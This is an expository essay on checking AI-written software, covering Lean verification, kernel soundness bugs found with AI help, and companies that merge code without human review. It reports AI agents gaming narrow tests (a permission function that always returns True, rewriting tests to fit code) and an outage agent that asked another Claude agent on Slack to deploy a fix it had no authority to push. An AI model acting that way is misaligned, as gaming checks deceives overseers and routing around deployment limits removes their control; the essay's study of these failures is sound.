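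### What 105 million test runs found

Kiran Gopinathan looked for faults in lean-zip by *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for crashes. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), he describes removing the theorems and documentation from the code so that the Claude agent doing the work wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory faults in the code written in Lean, but it had found one fault in the part of lean-zip that reads archives and one in Lean's runtime.

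A clean result over that many runs is impressive for a compression library, since memory faults have recurred in zlib for decades. The round-trip theorem explains only part of the result, because many of the fuzzers' inputs were malformed files, which the theorem does not cover. The agent itself credited Lean's type system, which rules out whole classes of memory error in any Lean program. The experiment had no unverified Lean program for comparison, so it can't show how much of the result came from the proofs and how much from the language.

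The archive fault allowed a denial of service, an attack that makes a program unusable. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the recorded size against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the recorded size first. Nobody had proved anything about lean-zip's archive reader, although the compression code had extensive proofs. Gopinathan compares this with CompCert, a verified C compiler. In 2011, researchers found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

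A better proof would have prevented this failure. If the specification had required that the reader never request more bytes than the file contains, no agent could have proved that the existing code met this requirement, and the failed attempt would have exposed the missing check.

The runtime fault was at a lower level, in how Lean reserved memory. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n*, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. A 64-bit processor's arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so when *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came out as 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes, then let the program read far more data into that space, overwriting the memory beyond it. Every version of Lean up to then had the fault, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it.

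No theorem about lean-zip's own code could have revealed this fault, because that part of the runtime is written in C++ and every Lean proof assumes that it works. The missing proof about archive sizes would have prevented lean-zip from triggering the fault this way, since the malicious file used the same unchecked number, but other Lean programs would have remained exposed. Catching the fault would have required a proof about the runtime, or one about the finished machine code with the runtime included, as in Leip's approach.

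### False proofs that Lean accepted

In July 2026, people got invalid proofs past a proof checker twice within a week, both times with help from AI, although Kleppmann had called this "virtually impossible".

Patrick Hulin used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find the first fault. According to the release note for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), a malicious program could use the fault to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. The fault did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs.

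Then Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians have long believed this but have not proved it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how the false proof worked. A definition in Lean can have parameters that its contents never use. When the kernel processed certain nested definitions, it dropped such parameters before checking their types. An expression of the wrong type could therefore go unnoticed and be used to derive a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The security researcher Jonathan Brossard used the same fault to "prove" that 0 = 1 (*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, 2026).

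Gopinathan traced the false proof to the kernel on 28 July, and the Lean team had a fix ready an hour after his report. The team acknowledged in the release note for version 4.32.2 (2026) that this fault did get past comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in security and found more mistakes. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) list the repairs, including one for another fault that could get past comparator when no second checker was in use.

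An honest programmer would be unlikely to trigger these faults by accident, because exploiting them takes code that sends definitions directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally catches such errors. Kleppmann's argument therefore still holds for a model that merely makes mistakes, but it is weaker for an agent that searches for any way to get a proof accepted. Brossard quotes de Moura's comment that "this is going to keep happening" because AIs are so good at exploiting such faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises mathematicians to run several tests on AI-generated Lean code before relying on it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code, and a month later nobody had systematically run those tests on that code.

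Brossard is most concerned about certification. The highest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, requires mathematical proof that a product matches its specification. A company that had used Lean for these proofs would have to recheck them with a repaired kernel. That would be a nuisance, but it would take mostly computer time, whereas a company that lost confidence in a human reviewer would need people to reread everything the reviewer had approved.

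*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a different kind of failure, which the firm stresses was not a fault in the kernel. Lean can work out a function's result from its logical definition or by running the compiled code, which is faster. The two methods disagreed for one function that extracts a piece of a text. When the piece was set to start at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. A proof that used both methods could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

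The trick works only if a proof uses the `native_decide` option, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean's command for listing a proof's assumptions shows when a proof uses this option, and a team can reject all such proofs. The Lean developers fixed the memory error behind the fault in about three hours, and the remaining mismatch between the compiled function and its logical definition in five days. A proof that the two match would have prevented the fault.

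### Running several checkers

Lean keeps a full record of each proof, so other programs can check it too. The main independent checker, nanoda, is written in Rust, while the official kernel is in C++. Nanoda also accepted the false Collatz proof, and Brossard concluded that rechecking had not been enough. De Moura gives a more favourable account, in which nanoda did check the place that Lean's kernel skipped, but Kumar used a week-old copy with an unrelated fault that nanoda's developer had already fixed. The false proof needed both faults to pass both checkers.

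In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the older proof assistant Isabelle, doubts the value of keeping full proof records. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that a kernel had let through. He compares keeping the records to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it breaks down too. He also thinks that systems which keep them put too much into their kernels, which leaves more room for faults. He prefers a design in which only a small set of protected functions can create a theorem, and the system need not store the proof.

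Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further faults Selsam had found. That partly answers Paulson, because nanoda would have stopped false proofs built on those faults, although an AI search found the faults themselves. How much a second checker adds depends on how different it is from the first. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its developer had copied the relevant part of the kernel's design.

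By October 2026, the Lean team had added four more checkers to Lean and a single command that runs them all, as De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that con-leche can never accept a contradiction, as long as the set theory behind the proof is itself free of contradictions. A proof of this kind would have prevented the Collatz fault. De Moura says the unfinished verification of lean4lean would also have uncovered the fault when it reached that part of the code.

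Users of con-leche must still trust the official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche, and Lean's compiler and runtime, which turn con-leche into a working program and were the source of Gopinathan's overflow. The team therefore translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. Lean's compiler and Rust's are very unlikely to share exactly the same fault, so a false proof is unlikely to pass both versions.

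Size is a more practical limit. Con-leche checks the 2.5 million lines of Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds. But the largest project de Moura lists has more than 50 million lines, and he says the present method of running outside checkers does not scale that far.

### The forecasts

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that formal verification would become mainstream "in the foreseeable future", and that habit would soon be a bigger obstacle than technology. Two months later de Moura went further. He expects engineers to rebuild the critical layers of the world's software with proofs included, starting with cryptography, then core libraries, storage engines, network protocols and compilers. He is unsure only about when this will happen. He also expects certification in fields such as aviation and medical devices to take weeks instead of years. De Moura created Lean, so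 he has an interest in this future, though he says he would consider the mission a success even if a better system replaced Lean.

The early adopters' work matches his order of work. Microsoft is verifying its main cryptographic library as engineers rewrite it in Rust. Son Ho, who is working on the verification, says in slides by Lean's developers, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Amazon has verified the engine that decides who may access what in its Cedar system. The makers of the messaging app Signal have joined an effort to verify its protocol and the Rust code behind it.

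Software of this kind is the easiest to specify. Many people depend on it, it changes slowly, and a published standard often already defines what it must do. De Moura notes that zlib has a clean standard and is simpler than a database or a distributed system. Most companies' own software has no such document. A shop has to decide for itself, for example, what its checkout should do when a customer returns half of a discounted bundle, and perhaps nobody there has decided yet. De Moura expects engineers to spend more time on questions like that. He admits that some are not technical at all, because a specification for a voting system or a medical device encodes values, and someone has to decide whose values those are.

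## The view that most changes can ship without a person reading them

The first two views both have a person read either the change or a specification before software ships. Supporters of the third view, such as Monperrus, think most changes can ship without a person reading either. They rely on AI reviewers and automated tests to find faults, and on quick repairs when a fault gets through. A few teams treat every change this way, while others sort changes by risk and have engineers read only the dangerous ones.

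### StrongDM's ban on human review

StrongDM makes software that controls who can use a company's computer systems. In July 2025 it set up a three-person team to find out how far it could get without writing any code by hand. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's two rules, which are that people must not write code and must not review it. McCarthy thinks this became practical with a Claude model released in October 2024. On long tasks, earlier models had accumulated small errors until the program failed, but with this one the code tended to improve as the agent kept working.

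Ordinary tests soon proved inadequate. Suppose a test checks that a manager can open the payroll file. An agent can pass it with this function:

```python
def can_open(user, file):
    return True
```

The function lets everyone in, not only the manager. McCarthy reports that agents took this kind of shortcut when the tests were narrow. Adding tests only partly solves the problem, because they are usually in the same codebase as the program, and an agent can rewrite a test to match the code.

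The team therefore turned to *scenarios*, stories of someone using the product from start to finish. In one, a new employee might ask for access to a finance spreadsheet, get a manager's approval, and lose the access when the project ends. The team often kept scenarios outside the codebase, and an agent that has never seen a scenario can't write code to fit that scenario alone. McCarthy compares scenarios to a holdout set, the examples that machine-learning researchers keep out of training to test whether a model has learned anything general.

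A language model judges whether each run through a scenario would have satisfied the user. The team calls the resulting fraction *satisfaction*:

```text
satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs observed
```

The team prefers a fraction to a pass or fail because much of its software contains AI agents, which may respond differently to the same request. But an average can hide a serious fault. With 50 scenarios run 20 times each, a program could score 98 percent even if a dismissed employee kept their access in all 20 runs of one scenario. Someone has to decide that this failure matters more than a clumsy message. Hiding the scenarios from the agents that write the software may also work less well over time, because the results guide their next attempts and, after enough failures, they may in effect have learned what the scenarios contain.

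StrongDM's product works with services such as Slack, Google Drive and Okta, which manages company logins. Thousands of simulated users would quickly hit these services' usage limits and set off their abuse detection, so the team had agents build working copies of six of them. Willison (2026), an outside programmer, describes his October 2025 visit to the team in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*. As he understood it, the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write a program that behaved like the service. The team aimed for full compatibility with the service's most popular client libraries, the ready-made code other programs use to connect to it.

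The team can use these copies to run thousands of scenarios an hour and rehearse failures that would be dangerous on a live service. However, a copy built this way lacks any behaviour that can't be learned from the documentation and libraries, so code could pass every scenario and still fail with the real Slack.

Willison was impressed, though he called security software "the last thing you would expect" a team to build from unreviewed AI code. He also doubted the economics. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on model use for each engineer, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. Neither reports how many faults or break-ins the software has had in use. Ordman (2026), in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*, announced the completed sale of StrongDM a month after McCarthy's article, but the sale is weak evidence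 of the quality of the company's unread code.

### A million lines at OpenAI

OpenAI has tried a slightly looser rule on an internal product, where people may review changes but don't have to. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that three engineers started with an empty codebase in August 2025 and let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write everything in it. The team later grew to seven. Five months after the start, the codebase held about a million lines from roughly 1,500 merged changes, and hundreds of people had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long. The engineers averaged 3.5 changes each per day. At nearly 700 lines per change, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day to review them all.

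An engineer starts a change by describing a task. Codex writes the code, reviews it, has other agents review it, and revises it until all the agents approve. At first, people still delayed the work because they had to test the product themselves, so the team enabled Codex to start a separate copy of the product for each change, operate it through a browser and read its logs. Codex can now reproduce a reported bug, record a video of the failure, fix it and record another video of the repaired version.

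Automatic rules now make some of the checks that reviewers used to make. For example, the team divides the code for each area of the business into six layers, from basic data definitions to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in one direction only. *Linters*, programs that scan code for broken rules, reject changes that violate this order, and their error messages include instructions for the agent on how to repair the code. Other linters enforce naming conventions and limit file size. When a review comment or a user's bug report exposes a gap, the team adds the lesson to the documentation. If that isn't enough, the team writes a new linter rule, which checks every later change without a person having to make the same judgement again.

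This is also Lopopolo's answer to the problem of unwritten knowledge. He accepts that an agent can't use what engineers know or once agreed in a chat, so the team writes as much of it as possible into the codebase. But the engineers may not think of a rule until they see the code, as with the bank's limit on payment attempts.

Agents also copy whatever patterns they find, including bad ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but could not keep up. They then wrote "golden principles", such as using shared helper code instead of writing a new version each time. Background agents now look for violations and propose small repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute, and they merge automatically.

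Few checks can block a merge. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce changes this quickly, a team loses less by fixing mistakes than by waiting, though he concedes that this policy would be irresponsible for a team producing changes slowly. Mistakes would do far more damage in a payment system than in an internal tool with a few hundred users, however fast the agents worked.

Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, says OpenAI's measures keep the code tidy and maintainable, but objects that its account includes no verification of what the product does. This is a little harsh, since Codex operates the product and records videos of its bug fixes. But these videos show only that Codex repaired faults someone had already noticed. Codex also wrote the tests, and Lopopolo describes nothing like StrongDM's hidden scenarios. Böckeler adds that OpenAI has an interest in people believing AI can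 maintain code.

Lopopolo says that after five months the team didn't know whether the design of a program written entirely by agents would stay coherent over years. The team was also still learning where human judgement helps most. He warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment in rules and tools.

### How Anthropic sorts changes by risk

Anthropic removed people from the process more gradually. At first, its AI reviewers only commented on changes. Its early 2026 announcement of a version of the reviewer for customers, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, said that approving a change was "still a human call".

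By July, a person no longer read every change to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In an interview titled *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu explained that a designated owner still reads every change to the most critical parts of the program, while Claude alone can review changes to its outer layers. The team took more than six months to reach this point. It stopped requiring human review of particular files once the AI reviewer appeared to be catching every problem in them. After an incident, the team adds the change that caused it to a set of test cases and checks that later versions of the reviewer do no worse on them.

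Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes the controls across the whole company, where Claude writes about 80 percent of merged code. Anthropic sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or truly critical parts, including some entire codebases. Several AI agents, each with a narrow task, review every change. A new review agent starts in "shadow mode", where a person must approve its comments, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past it.

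People also check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier changes. Sampling can show how often the AI approves something it shouldn't, but it's a weak way to catch rare mistakes. If the AI approved 1,000 changes, 10 of them wrongly, people checking a random 5 percent would miss all 10 about 60 percent of the time. Weighting the sample by risk helps only if the mistakes are in changes that look risky. Clinton doesn't give Anthropic's sampling rate.

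Clinton does describe one occasion when a human review gate stopped an agent. Anthropic has an agent that investigates outages and may write a fix but not deploy it. After a model upgrade, this agent asked another Claude agent on Slack to push its fix. The fix may have been sound, but the agent had no authority to deploy it. Clinton concluded that companies should limit what an agent can reach, including other agents, instead of relying on its instructions.

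Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes the team's system as of October. A classifier reads each change and determines whether it needs approval from nobody, one person or two. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without any rise in incidents or *reverts* (merged changes that someone later undoes). The team releases new features to Anthropic employees first and then gradually to the public, and engineers can quickly switch off a feature that causes problems.

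*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) describes a team where changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control automated checks always need a person, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The team also limits AI review to three rounds, after one change went through more than 50 overnight. When the reviewer reaches the limit, it asks the author to rethink the change.

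Paddo objects that every reviewer in this system is Claude, so they may all miss the same faults. Clinton says that Anthropic's narrow review agents don't share blind spots, but copies of one model may share them even when given different tasks. In paddo's records, 29 of 51 reviews by other companies' models found a serious bug in a change that Claude had already reviewed, though these bugs all came from about ten changes.

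### What the companies' figures measure

Clinton reports that the share of Anthropic's changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. According to the March announcement, the first figure is from before the company introduced its AI reviewer and the second is from after. Neither figure measures how many faults were caught. Engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect, which suggests that most comments were reasonable, although a busy engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

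He also estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Those bugs had all escaped the checks in place at the time, so the estimate suggests that AI review can catch some bugs those checks missed. It can't show what would happen if people stopped reviewing, because it leaves out every bug that people caught. It may also overstate how well the AI reviewer handles new bugs if engineers had already tuned it on the same incidents.

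In later results for Claude Code, Wang reports that the number of merged changes more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40 percent. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 percent, total reverts would have risen by a fifth. The share can also fall without any improvement in checking, for example if agents start submitting many tiny changes that hardly ever go wrong. The models may have improved over those months too, so the result can't be credited to the review system alone.

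Clinton's second example is Intercom, which makes customer-service software. AI approves 19 percent of Intercom's changes, and downtime caused by faulty changes fell by 35 percent while deployments doubled. But according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, downtime fell during a nine-month drive to double the output of the whole research and development organisation, and automatic approval was only one part of that drive.

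Intercom also reports that engineers reverted 0.53 percent of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39 percent of human-written ones. These figures don't show whether AI approval is as safe as human approval, because they group changes by who wrote them, and people may have kept the harder tasks for themselves. The most direct evidence comes from a pilot in which AI approved just over 100 changes and nobody reverted any of them. With so few changes, the true revert rate could still have been close to 3 percent. The approving agent also accepts only smaller changes, which are easier to check.

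These are companies' accounts of their own work, and Anthropic sells the reviewer it describes. None of the accounts includes a control group. To isolate the effect of automatic approval, a company would have to randomly assign similar changes to human or AI approval.

Vercel, a company that hosts websites, came closer. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a language model that rates each change as high or low risk. The model is supposed to rate changes involving logins, payments, security or stored data as high risk, and changes rated high always go to a person. An agent can approve the rest. Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review and two of the 513 that people reviewed.

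The difference between the groups means little. If review had no effect on reverts, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group by chance nearly one time in five. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes was probably below 0.6 percent. That is reassuring for small changes to styling and documentation. But engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and may have requested review for the ones that worried them. The classifier also rated about 7 percent of changes affecting data integrity as low risk.

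Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports similar results from the messaging company Customer.io. AI approves more than 60 percent of its changes, and the first 500 or so caused no incidents in three months. Customer.io considers the size of a change separately from the evidence that it is safe, so the AI can approve a large change if it is tested well enough. The AI always refers changes to architecture or infrastructure to a person. Bates does not compare these results with those for similar changes that people approved.

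All these companies measure only failures that somebody noticed. An undiscovered security hole causes neither a revert nor an incident, and three months is too short to show whether unread code becomes harder to maintain.

### Osmani's change of mind

Addy Osmani, who works on Claude Code, used to advise developers to review every line of AI-generated code. He withdrew that advice in September in *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026). He still thinks every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but he no longer thinks a careful human reading of each line is the only way to review a change, or always the best one.

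He had already argued in *Agentic Code Review* that the right amount of review depends on who is building the software and for whom. In his September essay, he explains the difference by how hard it is to check work that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. Both are easy for a new colour on a marketing page, since a screenshot shows whether it is right and an engineer can restore the old one in minutes. A change to the way a bank stores balances takes great care to check, and restoring the old code would not repair balances that the new code had already corrupted.

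Osmani expects every industry to stop reading most of its code eventually, but at different speeds. Unlike Kleppmann, he stresses that language models differ from older code generators. Engineers can certify a tool that reliably gives the same output for the same input, but a language model doesn't do this, so trust has to come from the checks around it. He acknowledges that he isn't neutral, because he helps build a tool that writes code.

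In the same essay, he wrote that a person still approves what merges at Anthropic and decides how closely to look. Less than three weeks later, the article he co-wrote with Wang included a category of changes that need no person's approval. Both statements may be true if he counted authors who merge their own changes as approving them, but then a person's approval no longer means that a second person has looked at the change.

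### Whether human review has gone or moved

In each of these teams, people still make decisions that affect whether the software is right, even when they don't read the code.

| Team | Described by | Who approves an ordinary change | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongDM's factory | McCarthy | No person; a model judges scenario runs | What the specifications ask for and, apparently, which scenarios to keep |
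| OpenAI's internal product | Lopopolo | AI agents, though a person may review | Priorities, acceptance criteria, whether the result is good enough, and questions that agents refer to them |
| Claude Code | Wang | AI reviewers, plus nobody, one person or two | Which code always needs a person, whether to approve critical changes, and when to undo a release |
| Intercom's products | Intercom | AI for 19 percent of changes | The reviewer's guidance, the remaining approvals, and whether to roll back a release |
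| Vercel's main codebase | Vercel | AI for low-risk changes | What counts as high risk, and whether to approve high-risk changes |
| Customer.io's products | Bates | AI for over 60 percent of changes | The approval rules, and changes to architecture or infrastructure |

Some human judgement has moved earlier, to setting goals and acceptance criteria, and some has moved later, to watching the released product. At Anthropic, for instance, a new Claude Code feature must attract and keep enough employees as users before its public release. This can show that a feature is useful, but it is less likely to reveal a fault that users don't notice, such as a file that the wrong person could open.

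Review can also move from colleagues to the engineer responsible for the task. Estes (2026), in *Bad ideas that aren't bad anymore*, describes a team that stopped reviewing colleagues' changes about a month earlier. The engineer now has Claude write the code, reviews it, and merges it once the automated checks pass. Estes argues that this engineer understands the problem better than any colleague would, so the change still gets a second look. But that engineer also told Claude what to build, so if they misunderstood the customer's request, nobody else is in a position to notice.

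A change's author may have even less to do when agents handle the review comments. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, describes agents that fix problems found in review before the author returns to the change. The author may then approve code they neither wrote nor corrected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

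Anthropic recommends more caution to its customers. In its *AI in the PR review loop*, the AI reviewer's findings do not approve or block a change on their own. A team's technical lead writes the review policy and decides when a person must approve a change.

Reading fewer changes could help people read the remaining ones better, and Vercel has some evidence of this. Its reviewers' load fell from 13 changes a week to just over 5, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 percent. Yet reviewers still approved about 12 percent of high-risk changes with barely a look, almost the same share as before. Only one change caused an incident during the trial. It was high-risk, and the classifier had correctly sent it to a person, who approved it.

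## Whether a specification can be checked without asking a person

Under the second view, people can stop reading code because a machine checks it against a specification. If a machine could check the specification too, people might not have to read anything.

### Where the chain of checks ends

The case for thinking that a person must come in somewhere has four steps.

1. A machine checks code by comparing it with a specification.
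2. A machine can check the specification only by comparing it with another artefact, such as a test suite, an older program, a published standard or a second specification.
3. That artefact may be wrong too, and checking it takes yet another artefact.
4. The chain has to stop. Either a person has compared the last artefact with what they want, or nobody has.

Lahiri likewise concludes that a specification has no oracle except the user, because the intent exists only in the user's head.

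Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, concede the point even though they are trying to check specifications without human review. They treat intent as a set. Let W be all the pairs of input and output that the user wants, and P all the pairs that the specification permits. In the terms used so far, which Dai and colleagues swap:

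```text
sound:      W ⊆ P   (the specification permits everything the user wants)
complete:   P ⊆ W   (the specification permits nothing else)
```

A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, can often prove that two specifications permit the same pairs. It can't compare P with W, because W is "known only to the user".

Lahiri recommends comparing code, its documentation and its formal annotations, and a slip in one will often show up as a disagreement. But if all three come from the same misreading, they will agree. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) shows how easily this happens. One model turned the entry requirements of clinical trials into specifications, a second wrote programs to apply the requirements, and a verifier compared the results. When both models worked from the same list of facts, already extracted from the text, the programs passed at the first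 attempt for 50 of 52 documents. An error in that list would have gone into both the specifications and the programs.

Software that nobody has checked against what people want may still be exactly right, and a team may reasonably ship it if a mistake would do little harm. The argument is only that nobody has confirmed that it is right.

### Where test oracles get their standard

Each source of test oracles that Barr and colleagues list depends on a decision someone made. The table applies their categories to the request to remove duplicates from [1,2,3,2,4].

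| Kind of oracle | Example | Whose decision it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | Each number in the result occurs exactly once in the original | The person who wrote or approved the rule |
| Derived from an older version | The new program must give the same list as the old one | Whoever accepted the old program's behaviour |
| Derived from a relation between outputs | Joining the list to a copy of itself must not change the result | Whoever decided that the relation should hold |
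| Implicit | The program must not crash | Almost everyone, so nobody needs to ask |
| Human | A user looks at [1,2,3,4] and says that the 2 should be gone | That user |

The third method, which testers call *metamorphic testing*, is attractive because it needs no expected output, only a rule about how outputs relate. The rule in the table is right if the user wants one copy of each number. It is wrong if the user wants every repeated number removed, because every number in the doubled list repeats and the result should be an empty list.

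Implicit oracles come closest to working without human input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Security could be assumed as a requirement without asking each library's users, but a secure library can still compute the wrong thing.

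Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications on oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012. They found only 56 that dealt with the case where no automatic oracle is available, although they say most testers in industry are in that position and have to judge outputs by hand.

### Measuring a specification with tests and altered outputs

Computers can still do a lot to check a specification once people have supplied some examples. Lahiri describes a method that needs only tests, not a program. Each test has an input *i* and its correct output *o*. The computer first checks whether the specification accepts every test. Then it changes each correct output to a different one, *o′*, and counts how many of the altered pairs the specification rejects.

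```text
sound on the tests:  the specification accepts every pair (i, o)
completeness:        altered pairs (i, o′) rejected ÷ all altered pairs tried
```

Lahiri's example is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the common elements of two lists, *a* and *b*. In ordinary notation, it has two lines:

```text
for every x:  if x is in the result, then x is in a and x is in b
no value occurs twice in the result
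```

Expert reviewers labelled it "strong". Take *a* = [1,2,3] and *b* = [2,3,4], where the right output is [2,3], and try four altered outputs.

| Output | Original specification | Repaired specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2,3], the right one | accepts | accepts |
| [2,3,4] | rejects | rejects |
| [2,2,3] | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [] | accepts | rejects |

The original rejects two of the four altered outputs, so its completeness on this small sample is 50 percent. It forbids wrong elements but never requires the right ones, and a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The repair changes "if" to "if and only if":

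```text
for every x:  x is in the result if and only if x is in a and x is in b
```

Now 3 must be in the result because it is in both lists, and all four altered outputs fail. Across the evaluation, the automatic measures exposed three wrongly labelled specifications and two inconsistent ones, all of which the human labellers had missed.

Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* contains a similar mistake. Its sample test for a sorting function checks only that each number is no larger than the next, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

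A specification can also be too weak in one place and too strict in another. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives a machine-written specification for a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. A verifier accepted the code without errors, but the specification would allow the function to turn "b" into "Q", because it requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital. Its *precondition*, the statement of which inputs it covers, also excludes "+" and "~", which the function handles correctly.

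The usefulness of the completeness score depends on the altered outputs. Lahiri wants them to resemble mistakes that people and models make, since even a weak specification can reject nonsense. *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model propose plausible wrong answers, such as results that are off by one. It then uses the share that a specification rejects as a reward for training models to write better specifications.

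Someone still has to choose the right outputs. For the lists [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], the common elements could be [2] or [2,2]. The line forbidding repeated values is essential if the expected output in the tests is [2], but it makes the specification unsound if the expected output is [2,2]. Even the repaired specification accepts [3,2] for the earlier lists, which is a mistake only if the user cares about order.

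### An existing program as the standard

A team that translates an old C program into Rust can run both versions on the same inputs and investigate every difference, apparently without needing anyone's opinion. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, recommend this technique, called *differential fuzzing*, as a low-effort way to check whether a formal model behaves like the program it describes. They work for a company that sells verification, but they acknowledge its weaknesses, citing a test in which specifications written by leading AI models scored nearly 100 percent on syntax and only about 46 percent on agreement with the real code. When researchers asked Claude to specify how the Etcd data store implements the Raft algorithm, it produced a specification that passed every check but largely reproduced the one in the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd.

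*Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of computing researchers, goes further and suggests translating old programs into several new implementations that can be checked against one another.

An old program is a good oracle for testing its replacement because people have used it for years and complained when it did the wrong thing. In doing so, they checked it against what they wanted, though perhaps long ago and never in writing. The agents that wrote lean-zip benefited from this when they ran zlib's existing tests. But the old program also has faults that its users either never noticed or learned to live with, and the new version will copy them.

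Most software work, however, is meant to change what a program does. Lahiri calls the purpose of such an edit *change intent*. The existing code and tests record most of the behaviour people want, and the request describes what should be different. Suppose a payroll program rounds overtime payments down, and the finance department asks for ordinary rounding. A comparison of the two versions will list every payment that changed. If the agent also changed how pension contributions are rounded, the comparison will show that too, but not whether the department would have wanted both changes.

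A translation or a speed improvement is different, because the results should stay the same. Someone has to decide once that the old behaviour is worth keeping, and machines can then check any number of such changes without further human input.

### Models that infer what people want

People often know what a colleague wants without asking, and a model trained on millions of human decisions may be able to predict it too. For example, almost anyone who asks for a sorted list of surnames wants alphabetical order. A company's old bug reports and review comments would give a model more evidence. Lahiri objects that a model resolves ambiguity by matching patterns, with no grounding in the particular user's intent, but such a guess can still be right for most users.

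It is hard to know when a specification is right. Having the model write it many times and keeping the most common version can fail, as Dai and colleagues show on a small task. The task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. The model Qwen3.6-Flash made 30 attempts. Only five were correct, while eight wrongly permitted −1 even when such a position existed, so a vote would have chosen the incorrect version.

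Their own method has the model express the intent in two small languages built for the task. Both can express the right specification, but they require differently structured formulas, so the model is less likely to make the same error in both. A solver then accepts the specification only if it can prove the two versions equivalent. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct was 42.9 percent higher than with the best alternative. Accepted specifications that allowed all the reference outputs rejected 96.2 percent of faulty program variants, up from 78.3 percent.

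That is a large gain without human review of each specification, but Dai and colleagues could measure it only because the benchmarks included correct answers. Their case study shows that the two versions sometimes disagree because the request is ambiguous. The method can then reveal the ambiguity, but the user still has to say which reading they meant.

Longer texts leave more room for disagreement. In the main part of Maji's experiment, each model read the trial requirements for itself. One small model playing both roles agreed with itself on 59.3 percent of the documents, and the most capable pair agreed on 34.4 percent. Some of the disagreement arose because Maji told one model to follow the literal wording and the other to infer what the text implied. Stronger models might also agree more often, though in this experiment the newer pair agreed less often than the older model did with itself.

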